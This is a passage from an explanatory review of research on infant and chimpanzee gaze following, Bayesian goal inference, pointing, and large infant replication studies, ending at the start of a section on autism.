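Silverstein and colleagues expected eighteen-month-olds to follow looks in all four directions, as the robot eventually did. The infants did not, so nobody has yet observed the second stage in babies with this test. Eye movements alone are a faint cue, and babies might do better with a full turn of the head. For now, the experiment only weakly supports the robot as a model of infants. The robot is much better evidence for the narrower claim that a system can learn to follow gaze without any idea of what a person sees.

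### Minds or rules about behaviour

Povinelli's challenge also applies to more impressive abilities than gaze following. In *What Young Chimpanzees Know About Seeing* (1996), he and Timothy Eddy let seven young chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. In one test, one person had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside hers. In another, one wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore it over her mouth. In most tests, the chimpanzees showed no preference for the person who could see them. They chose well from the start when one person faced them and the other had her back turned, but not when both had their backs turned and one looked over her shoulder. With practice they improved on some tests, as they would if they were learning rules such as "beg from the one whose face is showing". Yet chimpanzees in the same laboratory readily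 followed a person's gaze, even when only her eyes moved.

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Tomasello replied that begging from people is an odd test for animals that normally compete for food. In *Chimpanzees Know What Conspecifics Do and Do Not See* (2000), they placed a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates went for the hidden piece more often, even when the experimenters released them slightly early so that they had to choose before the dominant moved. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent. In a follow-up, subordinates were also more willing to go for hidden food if the dominant had not watched the experimenters hide it, or if another dominant had replaced the one that watched.

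Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk answered in 2003 that an animal would do just as well by following a rule about behaviour, such as staying away from food that a dominant has faced. For the follow-up, the animal only needs to remember which dominant faced the food. They argued more generally that anyone who predicts another's behaviour uses one visible event, such as a face turned towards food with nothing in the way, to predict another, such as a grab for the food. A mind-reader predicts the grab by inferring "she sees it", while a behaviour-reader has learned that when a face is turned that way, a grab tends to follow. Both make the same prediction, so a correct prediction can't show which of them made it. The same objection applies to experiments that time how long infants look at an unexpected action.

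It is easy to invent a rule after each new result, so the rules multiply as results accumulate. Andrew Whiten explained in 1996 why the number of rules matters. If an animal uses five cues to what others can see and makes four kinds of prediction from them, separate rules from each cue to each prediction would take twenty links. If all the cues feed into a single inner state, and the predictions all come from that state, nine links are enough. An animal that learns a new cue and at once applies it to all four predictions probably has such a state. Povinelli can still reply that the state represents a kind of behaviour, such as having had a clear line to the food, rather than an experience of seeing. But the more cues and predictions the state connects, the less it differs from a simple concept of seeing.

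The two accounts also predict different results in some experiments. In 1998 Cecilia Heyes suggested letting chimpanzees wear two pairs of goggles, one they can see through and one they can't, and then testing how they treat others who wear them. Meltzoff and Brooks's trick blindfold uses the same design. Success in either test is harder for the lean view to explain than gaze following is, because a rule about how wearers behave has to be learned by watching wearers. Deák and Triesch prefer simple explanations for infants but, unlike Povinelli, accept that at least some apes use information about others' mental states.

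### Why a simple explanation does not rule out understanding

Silverstein and colleagues concede that infants who learn to follow gaze from reward may also understand intentions. Showing that a simple mechanism would be enough usually doesn't rule out a richer one, but it removes a reason to assume one, so gaze following alone shouldn't count as evidence that a baby grasps what others see or want. Jasso and colleagues make the same concession and add that the habits their model acquires could be a foundation for a more sophisticated understanding. In that case, gaze following would begin without an understanding of minds, as the lean view holds, but could still lead to one, as the rich view holds.

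It remains unclear whether infants need to understand minds to follow gaze, because researchers can't directly inspect what an infant represents. Nagai and colleagues could inspect their robot's network, and they found that some units responded to whether a person was looking up or down and others to whether she was looking left or right. They had trained the network only to turn these directions into camera movements, and it would have produced the same movements whatever she thought of the object or intended to do with it.

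## The view that attention is evidence only to a reasoner about goals

What can be called the inferential account holds that a look is evidence about a person's goal only to an observer who has a model of which goals produce which looks. To infer why someone is looking at a kettle, for example, the observer needs knowledge that the look itself doesn't provide, such as what people use kettles for and when they check them.

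### From looks to goals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how such a model would work:

P(goal | look) = P(look | goal) × P(goal) / P(look)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the look. P(look | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to look there. P(look) is the same for every goal and only scales the results so that they add up to one.

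The woman is at the table with the mug, the kettle and the cloth. The man opposite thinks she is about to make tea or clear the table, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose someone making tea would look first at the mug with probability 0.6, and someone clearing the table would do so with probability 0.5, since the mug has to be cleared too. Someone making tea would then look at the kettle with probability 0.6, but someone clearing the table would do so with probability only 0.1, because the kettle stays where it is.

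| | Make tea | Clear the table |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any look | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a look at the mug | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the look at the mug | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Chance of a look at the kettle next | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both looks | 0.88 | 0.12 |

He learns almost nothing from her look at the mug, because it is about equally likely under both goals. Her look at the kettle is six times as likely if she is making tea, so he learns a lot from it.

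A system that only tracks gaze would output "mug, kettle" and nothing about tea. The man reaches a probability of 0.88 for tea because of what he knows about tea and tidying. If dinner had just ended and he had given tea a starting probability of only 0.1, the same two looks would have raised it to 0.44.

He can also be confidently wrong, because the calculation divides probability only among the goals he has thought of. Suppose he adds instant coffee, which involves the same mug and kettle, and starts with all three goals equally likely. After both looks, tea and coffee are at about 0.47 each. More looks at the mug and kettle won't distinguish them, though a look at the tea caddy might. Later proofs about learning from behaviour show that some goals remain indistinguishable however much behaviour an observer sees.

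### Planning in reverse

The 0.6 and the 0.1 are invented, and a real observer has to get such numbers from somewhere. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggest that people get them by assuming that others act more or less rationally. Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it cheaply. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goal would have made them sensible. In the model, the probability of an action depends on how well it serves the goal:

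P(action | goal, surroundings) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

As in the reward-learning example, β sets how strongly the person favours the better options. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into probabilities of goals.

Baker and colleagues tested this on sixteen people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three possible destinations, A, B and C. Participants were told that the dot was an alien heading for one of them. In some mazes, the wall in the middle had a gap. When the dot went around this wall and its latest steps led equally towards A and B, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. A dot heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap.

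The best version of the model, which allowed the dot's goal to change occasionally, correlated 0.97 with people's ratings. A much simpler rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two differed mainly in the few cases where an earlier choice mattered, like the detour around the wall. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path before judging the dot's goal at an earlier point, and the gap was somewhat larger, at 0.95 against 0.91. The equivalent rule for gaze would be "she wants whatever she last looked at", which might also be right most of the time in an ordinary kitchen. A machine could therefore score well on many tests of goal prediction without doing anything like inverse planning.

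Glances are also harder than steps to explain by assuming that people act rationally. Walking around a wall takes effort, so it needs a reason, but glancing at a cloth takes almost no effort. An observer therefore has to know what information each task requires, for instance that people check the water before switching on a kettle. Looking also changes what a person believes. Baker and colleagues outline, but do not build, a fuller model in which beliefs depend on what the person can see, and actions depend on both beliefs and goals. In that model, a glance into the kettle would be evidence that the person wants hot water and that they now know whether the kettle has water in it.

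Later systems have relaxed some of the assumptions. Because people make mistakes in their plans, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan only a little way ahead and then replan, which lets the system infer goals even from failures and backtracking. *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2020) combines gaze with a planning model to give each possible intention a probability. *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze* (Le, Singh and Miller, 2021) addresses the problem that people who know they are being watched may deliberately look at the wrong thing.

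Robots that people operate remotely now use the same approach. The system in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) updates the probability of each goal based on the direction the operator steers and where she looks. It uses gaze data only from moments when her eyes stay fairly still for at least a tenth of a second, because people see little while their eyes are jumping. The designers give the system its set of possible goals, which the man at the table has to work out for himself.

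### Outcomes and objects

In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003), Csibra, one of the two psychologists who proposed natural pedagogy, explains why following a look and inferring a goal may be separate abilities. He distinguishes two ways an action can be about something. Someone who twists a corkscrew into a bottle is trying to bring about a future state, an open bottle, while someone who points at a car is drawing attention to a thing that is already there. An observer who interprets an action as goal-directed considers whether it is an efficient way to reach some outcome. Interpreting it as referential means looking for the object it indicates and, once the observer is old enough, working out why that object is relevant.

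Babies seem to expect efficient movement and infer hidden obstacles by about their first birthday. Csibra and his colleagues showed infants an animation of a ball jumping over an obstacle to reach another ball, then took the obstacle away. Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer when the ball jumped anyway than when it rolled straight across, even though they had seen it jump before. They apparently expected the ball to take the efficient route. In another animation, a screen hid the space the ball jumped over. When the screen was removed, twelve-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it, as if they had inferred an obstacle from the jump.

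Csibra argues that babies can do all this without attributing any mental states. They need only relate an action to an outcome and to the physical obstacles in between. The maze model that Baker and colleagues tested does not represent beliefs either. The inferential account therefore requires a model of goals, but it may not require a theory of mind unless the person is mistaken about something, such as whether the kettle is full.

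In Csibra's view, infants start with separate systems for outcomes and objects and combine them during their second year. Gaze following belongs to the object system, while making tea is an outcome, so inferring from a person's gaze that she intends to make tea requires using information from the object system in the outcome system. Csibra proposes this transfer as a demanding test of whether infants attribute mental states. Phillips, Wellman and Spelke had reported in 2002 that one-year-olds who saw a person look happily at one object were surprised when she then held a different one. Csibra replied that the infants never saw her reach for anything, so they might only have noticed that she was now connected with a new object.

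The same test would suit machines. A program might be excellent at both locating gaze and predicting where a moving hand will end up, yet never use gaze to make that prediction.

### Why a pointing gesture needs a purpose

One pointing gesture can have many meanings, as the example of the bicycle leaning against the tree showed. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) models how a listener chooses among them. In its example, the younger of two hunters in a forest notices a broken stick and thinks nothing of it. When the older hunter points at the same stick, he realises that their prey has passed this way. He has seen nothing new, so he must have learned this from her pointing.

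Their model explains this by having the listener consider why the information would help him now. It works as follows:

1. The pointer predicts what the listener will do, given what he believes.
2. She judges how well that would turn out, given what she knows.
3. She works out how much better he would do if she pointed. The bigger the improvement, the more likely she is to point.
4. The listener works out which facts would have made her point, and revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

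Suppose the man is about to switch on the kettle and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is empty. The woman points at it. He thinks there is an 80% chance she would point if it were empty, because that would save the kettle, and a 10% chance if it were full, because pointing would then achieve little. Her gesture therefore raises his probability that it is empty from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%, and he should look inside. If he had been loading a tray with things to wash, the same gesture would more likely have meant that the kettle needed washing too. To interpret the gesture in either case, he needs to know what he is doing, what she knows and that she is trying to help.

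Jiang and colleagues tested the model in a simulated hunt for a monster called the Wumpus. The monster is in one of three squares, and the hunter has a single arrow, worth 100 points if it hits and −100 if it misses. He detects a stench 85% of the time on squares near the monster and 15% of the time elsewhere. A guide knows where the monster is but can only point, or not point, at a stench the hunter has already smelled. One version of the hunter ignored her, another counted the stench twice whenever she pointed, and a third reasoned about why she would point. The hunter that reasoned about her scored highest overall. Since it beat the hunter that counted the stench twice, the benefit did not come merely from giving the evidence more weight.

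Jiang and colleagues predicted that pointing would help only when the penalty for each step was between the extremes they tested. With a 9-point penalty, hunters would shoot in a hurry, and with a 1-point penalty, they would gather plenty of evidence anyway. As predicted, the three versions did not differ reliably at either extreme. But the overall analysis found no reliable sign that the benefit depended on the penalty, so this prediction has only weak support. The simulation was also a best case, because the guide chose when to point in exactly the way the hunter assumed.

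*A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later tested part of the theory on twenty students, who could warn a computer-controlled player about only one of three hidden monsters. The model's predictions correlated 0.70 with the students' choices. In some mazes, every route to one monster passed through another, so warning about the far one alone was of little use. Students chose the more useful warning in these mazes 80% of the time. When people took over as players, they scored an average of 55 with a helper that used the model and 43 with one that always pointed to the nearest monster. The results support the idea that people point at what will help. They don't test how a listener works out what an ambiguous gesture means, because pointing in this game always meant "there is a monster here".

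### Whether attention could teach the model

Critics of the inferential account can object that an infant or a neural network might learn its model of goals from attention itself, rather than needing one beforehand. Suppose a network trains on recordings of 1,000 people at the table, 500 of whom made tea and 500 of whom cleared up. Of those who made tea, 180 looked first at the mug and next at the kettle, as did 25 of those who cleared up. So 180 of the 205 people who looked in that order, or 88%, made tea. The network could match the man's answer just by learning this frequency, without anyone programming in a model of how people make tea.

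This is a good objection to any version of the account that requires the model to be built in. But the recordings also showed what people did next. Without those outcomes, the network could learn that some people look from the mug to the kettle, but not that those people tend to make tea.

What the network has learned may also fail in a new situation. If the kettle is dirty and has to be cleared away with everything else, people clearing the table will look at it as often as people making tea. The man can work this out, so his estimate will stay at about 55% after both looks, whereas a network that has only learned the old frequencies will still give 88%. Baker and colleagues draw a similar contrast between earlier systems, which estimated the probabilities of actions from large datasets, and a principle such as rationality, which also gives predictions for situations nobody has recorded.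 A network trained on enough different kitchens might learn the more general relation, and testing it in changed situations would show whether it had.

Infants can also learn about outcomes from their own actions. The simulated learners from the blindfold experiment in *Gaze Following as Goal Inference* (Friesen and Rao, 2011) get their model this way. They support the objection less than they seem to, because a "goal" in that paper is only the place where the mentor they watch wants to direct her gaze. A learner could infer that the mentor wants to look at the mug, but not that she wants tea, because tea is not among the goals it considers. A baby might go further by noticing that she herself looks at a cup before she reaches for it.

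Machines can also learn about goals from text. The system in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is, given a goal and a belief. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes its own model of the person, including which mental states matter, and adjusts it as needed. The inferential account is therefore most plausible if it holds only that gaze is not enough by itself, and allows the model of goals to come from experience, language or anything else that connects gaze with purposes.

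### Where the three views disagree

This weaker version is compatible with much of the other two views. The remaining disagreements concern three questions that experiments can address.

| Question | Sharing attention leads to understanding | Gaze following needs no understanding | Attention is evidence only with a model of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does gaze following occur without understanding? | Perhaps at first, but by about twelve months it expresses understanding or is leading to it | Yes, and it can stay that way | Yes, because finding the object and inferring the goal are different tasks |
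| Can understanding occur without gaze following? | Only later or less well, unless the child can share attention in some other way | Yes, since neither depends on the other | Yes, if speech, touch or movement provides the evidence |
| Does training on attention improve goal inference? | Yes, especially if the learner takes part in shared activities | Only through associations, which fail when circumstances change | Yes, if the learner can connect looks with outcomes |

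An improvement after training on human gaze would not by itself settle the last question, because it could have several causes. Gaze might only show the network which part of a cluttered picture matters, in which case a box drawn around the relevant object should help just as much. If the network is using gaze as evidence about a particular person's goal, replacing her gaze with that of someone who had a different goal in the same scene should change its answer. Even then, the network might have learned only that people look at kettles before making tea, so the test should include scenes where someone looks at the kettle in order to clear it away.

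## Whether infants who follow gaze understand what looking means

A baby may follow an adult's gaze by reflex, out of habit or because she wonders what the adult sees. Her head turns the same way in each case, so measuring gaze following more precisely won't show how much she understands. Brune and Woodward (2007), in *Social Cognition and Social Responsiveness in 10-month-old Infants*, criticize earlier reasoning as circular because researchers treated gaze following as both a result and a cause of understanding without measuring understanding separately.

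### What a bored baby notices

Habituation is a separate measure. Researchers repeat an event until the baby loses interest, then change something and time how long she looks. If she looks longer after one change than after another, she has presumably registered the difference. In Brune and Woodward's version, each trial lasts until the baby looks away for two seconds. The repetitions end when her looking time over three trials in a row falls below half her total for the first three. A baby who looked for 10, 8 and 6 seconds at first, 24 in all, would go on to the test once three consecutive trials totaled less than 12.

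Amanda Woodward used this method in 2003 to find out what babies register when they see someone look at something. A woman sat behind a small stage with a teddy bear on one side and a ball on the other, and repeatedly turned to look at one of them, such as the bear. The toys then changed places out of the baby's sight. In some test trials, the woman turned to the same side as before and now looked at the ball. In others, she turned to the other side and looked at the bear again. Babies who had registered only the direction of her turn should look longer when she turned to the other side, while those who had registered that she was looking at the bear should look longer when she looked at the ball.

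Twelve-month-olds looked longer when she looked at the ball, but seven- and nine-month-olds did not. Yet babies of all three ages followed her gaze in the same trials, spending more time on the toy she was looking at than on the other. The younger babies found the right toy but showed no sign of noticing that it was different from the one she had looked at before. They may have noticed and not cared, since a baby can register a change without looking longer at it.

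Theorists who credit infants with a richer understanding accept part of this. Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) write that infants understand the target of a look several months later than the target of a hand movement. It is also unclear how much the twelve-month-olds understood. Doherty, Anderson and Howieson suggest in *The rapid development of explicit gaze judgment ability at 3 years* that young children may think of looking at something as like touching it. Touch also connects a person with an object, and a child can notice that connection without any concept of a mind.

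### Comparing babies of the same age

Brune and Woodward tested 52 babies at about ten months, an age when only some should register what a look is directed at. Each baby visited the laboratory twice, about a week apart. On one visit, the woman in the habituation test only looked at the toy. On the other, she also pointed at it, touching it with her finger. The score for understanding was the share of the baby's looking time that went to the new toy rather than the new side, so 0.5 meant no preference.

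The researchers measured gaze following by counting how many of four targets around a playroom the baby found when an experimenter looked or pointed at them, and by timing how long the baby looked at the same toy as the woman during the habituation test. They also filmed the baby playing freely with a parent for ten minutes and recorded how much of that time both attended to the same toy.

| Measure | Correlation with understanding looks | Correlation with understanding points |
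|---|---|---|
| Following looks and points around the playroom | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Following the woman during the habituation test | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Sharing attention with a parent in play | 0.37 | −0.10 |

Only the 0.37 differed reliably from zero. The link for pointing was similarly narrow. The 20 babies who had begun to point averaged 0.59 for understanding points, reliably above 0.5, while the other 32 averaged 0.51. But the babies who pointed were no better than the others at understanding looks.

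These results fit the lean view best. At ten months, how well a baby followed gaze did not predict whether she registered what the look was directed at. The results are a problem for the claim that gaze following expresses understanding. In 1999 Tomasello called following, directing and sharing attention "different behavioral manifestations of this same underlying understanding". If he were right, babies who did well on one of these should tend to do well on the others, and on the understanding tests too. The results also support the inferential account, because it treats finding the object and interpreting the look as different tasks.

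The link with play fits the other half of the rich view, that sharing attention helps to produce understanding. However, babies who already understand looks may draw their parents into more play, and Brune and Woodward think the influence probably goes in both directions. Very little of the play was joint attention in the strict sense, which requires the baby to look back and forth between parent and toy. Of the 52 babies, 38 never did this for long enough to count, and the rest did it for an average of 2% of the session. Otherwise, the parent maintained the shared attention while the baby attended to the toy. Deák and colleagues found that babies at home spend much of their time watching their parents' hands, so babies who play more with a parent may simply get more practice at connecting looks with what people do to objects.

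The study is also small, with about 50 babies, and its measures are rough, since each understanding score comes from a single pair of test trials. The third of the babies who shared attention most averaged 0.58 for understanding looks, and the third who shared it least averaged 0.41. These groups differed from each other, but neither differed reliably from 0.5, so even the babies who shared attention most did not clearly pass the test. In a sample this small, the correlation of 0.04 between gaze following and understanding is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.31, so the two could still be modestly related. However, the same rough scores were enough to detect the link with play.

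Brune and Woodward also ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for measures that vary together without specifying the groups in advance. It put the two measures of following in one group, the two measures of understanding in another, and shared play with understanding looks in a third. They had about 8.5 babies per measure, when the usual ideal is ten, so a new sample might produce different groups. The result for pointing is also shaky. In the full sample, they found no reliable overall difference between babies who pointed and babies who didn't, and one appeared only after they dropped 16 babies to match the groups' ages. But an earlier study by Woodward and Guajardo had found the same link.

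Another worry is that a baby who has not fully habituated to an event may prefer to see it again. She would then look longer at the familiar pairing of woman and bear, and her score would fall below 0.5 even though she had noticed what the test is designed to detect. *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large study of when infants switch from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones, acknowledges that researchers poorly understand what determines these preferences.

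### Open eyes, closed eyes and barriers

A baby might follow a turning head because it is a large moving object, without caring about the eyes. In *The Importance of Eyes* (2002), Brooks and Meltzoff kept the head movement the same while an adult turned silently towards one of two identical toys with her eyes either open or closed. They tested 96 babies aged 12, 14 or 18 months and scored them from −4 to +4, as in the later blindfold experiments. The babies averaged 1.75 when the adult's eyes were open and 0.46 when they were closed, and the difference held at each age. On the first trial, 22 of 48 babies looked at the correct toy when her eyes were open, compared with 12 of 48 when they were closed.

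A lean theorist can explain this by saying that babies have learned that people with closed eyes rarely turn towards anything interesting. The babies' behaviour after finding the toy is harder to explain that way. They inspected it for an average of 1.9 seconds if the adult had turned with open eyes and 1.3 seconds if her eyes had been closed, although the toy was the same. In the open-eyes group, 28 of 48 babies also pointed at it at least once, compared with 8 of 48 in the closed-eyes group.

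In a second experiment, the adult wore a black cloth as either a headband or a blindfold. Babies of 14 and 18 months followed her more when she wore the headband. Those of 12 months followed her about equally, averaging 1.00 with the headband and 0.94 with the blindfold. Brooks and Meltzoff conclude that infants treat a look as connecting a person with an object, but add that infants may not understand that looking produces a mental state in the person.

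Other researchers put a screen between the adult and the toy. Eighteen-month-olds followed the adult's gaze through a window in the screen as readily as with no screen, while fourteen-month-olds treated the window like a solid screen. In *12- and 18-month-old infants follow gaze to spaces behind barriers*, Moll and Tomasello (2004) considered this test confusing for babies because the adult turns towards a toy that the baby can already see. They instead gave babies the barrier test used with animals, in which an adult leaned over, looked behind the barrier and said "Oh!" In the control trials, the adult looked just as excitedly at a toy on the wall.

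Eighteen-month-olds went to look on an average of 3.26 of the four trials, compared with 0.26 in the control trials. Twelve-month-olds averaged 0.90 and 0.10, and 12 of the 20 never went at all. In a second experiment, the adult in the control trials looked at a sticker on the front of the barrier, to make sure that babies were not just exploring whatever she had drawn their attention to. Twelve-month-olds then averaged 0.92 and 0.33, and eighteen-month-olds 2.83 and 1.00. (The article reports sixteen babies in each age group, but these averages only fit whole-number scores from twelve, so the exact figures are doubtful.)

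Moll and Tomasello considered this the best evidence so far that one-year-olds understand that others see things. It is good evidence for eighteen-month-olds, because a reflex doesn't make a child get up and walk, but most twelve-month-olds stayed where they were. Even an eighteen-month-old might have learned only that adults usually look at something interesting, which would also be a reason to go and check, and chimpanzees pass a similar test.

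### Expecting a look to lead to an action

A baby can pass all of these tests without expecting the looker to do anything next. *Infants' ability to connect gaze and emotional expression to intentional action* (Phillips, Wellman and Spelke, 2002) tested whether babies use a look to predict an action, which is closer to inferring a goal. A woman looked with delight at one of two toy kittens, a screen closed for two seconds, and when it opened she was holding that kitten. Once babies had lost interest, they saw her holding the other kitten. In some trials she had just looked at the kitten she ended up holding, and in others she had looked at the one she held before. The final scene was the same in both, so any difference in the babies' reactions had to come from the earlier look.

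Twelve-month-olds looked at the final scene for 7.6 seconds when the woman was holding the kitten she hadn't looked at, and 6.2 seconds when she was holding the one she had. Eight-month-olds looked for about 8 seconds either way. To check whether the older babies had just learned a pattern in the laboratory, Phillips and colleagues showed another group the reverse pattern, in which the woman repeatedly looked at one kitten and held the other. If these babies had learned that pattern, they should have found the normal sequence odd, but they looked at both sequences for about the same time. The first group therefore probably had their expectation before the experiment.

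In a harder version, the woman only looked and smiled during the repetitions, and babies did not see her hold a kitten until the test. Twelve-month-olds failed, but 14-month-olds passed, with 24 of the 32 looking longer at the mismatch. The older babies saw only four repetitions instead of six or more, which may account for some of their success.

The smile seems to matter a good deal. When Sodian and Thoermer repeated the first experiment without it, one group of 32 babies showed a marginal effect and another group of 32 showed none. Phillips and colleagues also mention an unpublished experiment by another team in which the woman looked at a toy with dislike, and babies looked longer when she then picked it up. This bears on Csibra's objection, because if babies had only connected the woman with whatever she looked at, a look of dislike should have made them expect her to hold the toy, just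 as a smile did. They apparently combined the look with the expression, as the inferential account predicts.

### Whether babies need to feel addressed

Natural pedagogy implies that young babies follow a person's gaze mainly when she has signalled that she is communicating with them. Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, tested this by showing six-month-olds films of a woman who turned to look at one of two toys. Before turning, she either looked up into the camera and raised her eyebrows or kept looking down while a moving cartoon covered her face. Babies followed her gaze only after the eye contact. In a second experiment, the cartoon appeared every time, with a voice saying "Hello". Babies followed her gaze when the voice was sing-song, but not when it was flat. Each condition had only ten babies.

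Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, suspected that eye contact gets babies to follow a person's gaze because it grabs their attention. They showed 22 six-month-olds similar films in which the woman made eye contact, did nothing, nodded, or shivered while looking down. The babies followed her gaze about as well after she shivered as after she made eye contact, but did not follow it when she had done nothing. Szufnarowska and colleagues declared one of the "central pillars" of natural pedagogy false.

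That claim is too strong for this evidence. Szufnarowska and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which consider an effect in only one direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the result for shivering would fall just outside the usual threshold for reliability (p ≈ 0.054) and the result for eye contact just inside it (p ≈ 0.043). The two effects are too similar to suggest that eye contact is special, but the study doesn't firmly establish either of them. The amount of attention can't be the whole explanation either. In Senju and Csibra's first experiment, babies looked at the woman's head for about as long when the cartoon covered it as when she made eye contact, yet the cartoon didn't lead them to follow her gaze. Szufnarowska and colleagues reply that the cartoon may have distracted babies from the woman, or confused them by suddenly disappearing.

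Later work has not ended the dispute. Ishikawa and colleagues cite a replication of Senju and Csibra's finding with five- to seven-month-olds in Vanuatu, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on Western parenting. *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* (2022) compared eye contact with shivering and with no signal, and attributes gaze following to how aroused the baby is. A systematic review, *Do the Eyes Have It?* (2021), found only a few studies that compared eye contact directly with other ways of getting a baby's attention, and their results conflict. There is better evidence that eye contact helps babies learn about objects. According to *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* (2025), several experiments found that seven- and nine-month-olds took in more about an object if an adult made eye contact with them. In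 one of these experiments, eye contact helped only if the adult then looked at the object.

Brune and Woodward's experiment poses a problem for natural pedagogy that neither side of this dispute seems to have pursued. Before every turn, the woman made eye contact with the baby and said "Hi" and then "Look". If such signals lead babies to expect a look to refer to an object, ten-month-olds should have registered which toy she was looking at, but as a group they did not.

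### Saying what someone is looking at

Children become able to answer questions about gaze much later than they begin to follow it. Doherty and colleagues tested 54 children aged two to four. An experimenter hid her eyes behind a card, moved them towards one of four objects without turning her head, lowered the card and asked, "Which one am I looking at?" Other tasks used photographs and drawings. In one, the child had to say which of two people was looking at a ball, so the child could not find the answer just by following someone's gaze. Only a minority of two-year-olds passed each gaze task, whereas at least half of the three-year-olds passed on nearly all of the tasks. The two-year-olds did well when asked what a man was pointing at, so they could understand questions of this kind.

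A second experiment tested finer judgements, with toy animals spaced 10 or 15 degrees apart. Someone guessing among the three animals on the correct side would be right a third of the time. Three-year-olds were right on 37% of trials, four-year-olds on 59%, six-year-olds on 77% and adults on 92%. Doherty and colleagues argue that if children were only becoming able to report what they already knew as infants, they should be accurate soon after they start answering. Because children improve so slowly, they conclude that judging gaze is a new skill that does not grow out of gaze following.

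The argument has a gap, which the researchers partly acknowledge. Most infant studies record only whether a baby looks to the correct side, so nobody knows how precisely babies follow gaze. If they follow it crudely, a single skill that gradually became more precise would produce the slow improvement. The films from the first experiment also show that children looked at the correct object about as often as they named it. The two-year-olds therefore often didn't follow the experimenter's eyes at all, rather than following them and failing to say where they led. They may have had no reason to look because they already knew all the objects. The experiment does establish that two-year-olds make poor use of eyes alone, though they can say what someone is looking at when the head turns too.

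### What large replications found

Most of the infant experiments described so far had between ten and thirty-two babies in each group. Larger projects have recently repeated some well-known studies of what infants understand about other people, with discouraging results. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked in advance to where a person with a false belief would search. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the experiment with 160 children, using the original films and with two of the original researchers on the team. Only about half of the children looked ahead to the right place even when the task did not involve anyone's beliefs, so their looks could not show much about whether they understood beliefs. In another large replication, Kaltefleiter (2022) found that children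 did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in the other, so something other than the person's belief may have been guiding their looks. The follow-up to the trick-blindfold experiment by Senju and colleagues relied on the same kind of look.

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment, has tested another famous result from 2007, that babies prefer a character who helps a climber up a hill to one who pushes the climber down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) combined data from 37 laboratories and 567 babies aged about five to ten months, and only about half of the babies chose the helper. A preference for helpers would have suggested that babies this young understood what the climber was trying to do.

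Neither this project nor the false-belief replications repeated Woodward's habituation test. Other experiments also place the change between nine and twelve months, which gives her finding some independent support. But the record of similar studies is a reason to treat any single result from a few dozen babies as provisional, including the link between shared play and understanding what looking means.

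The most relevant of these projects is ManyBabies 2, because it tested whether toddlers take account of what someone knows. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 703 adults looked differently depending on whether a person knew something, but 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. In pilot studies, though, toddlers had looked ahead to where a person's goal would take her. This pattern fits Csibra's argument that young children can relate actions to outcomes without representing what anyone knows. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open the possibility that toddlers understand the difference between knowledge and ignorance but the experiment failed to bring it out.

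## Whether gaze following and intention reading come apart in autism and blindness

Most children start following gaze and show the first signs of understanding intentions within months of each other, so it is hard to tell whether one ability depends on the other. Studying autistic people, blind people and people who gained their sight late in childhood can help, because many of them use gaze less than other people do, or use it differently. If people come to understand intentions by following gaze, those who follow it less should have more trouble understanding intentions.

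### What a double dissociation would show

Psychologists call it a dissociation when a group of children follows gaze well but does badly on a test of understanding intentions. This proves little by itself, because the intention test may just be harder or may require gaze following plus something else. In a double dissociation, a second group follows gaze badly but does well on the intention test. If both scores depended on one ability, the group with more of it would do at least as well as the other group on both tests. A single ability therefore can't explain results in which each group outperforms the other on one test.

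The method comes from research on adults with brain injuries, who had usually acquired both abilities before they lost one. It is less conclusive with children, because a child may need one ability to develop another, but not to keep it. For example, a ten-year-old who understands intentions well but rarely follows gaze may have followed it enough as a baby to develop that understanding. Children can also reach the right answer in an unusual way, and finding no difference between two small groups doesn't show that they are equal.

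Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others. Clinicians count unusual eye contact and difficulty with gaze among its signs, so people with the diagnosis will on average use gaze less almost by definition. Other differences are more informative. In Baron-Cohen's model, shared attention triggers theory of mind, so a child who shares attention less should also have trouble understanding pretending, knowing and believing.

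### Babies who follow gaze and later receive a diagnosis

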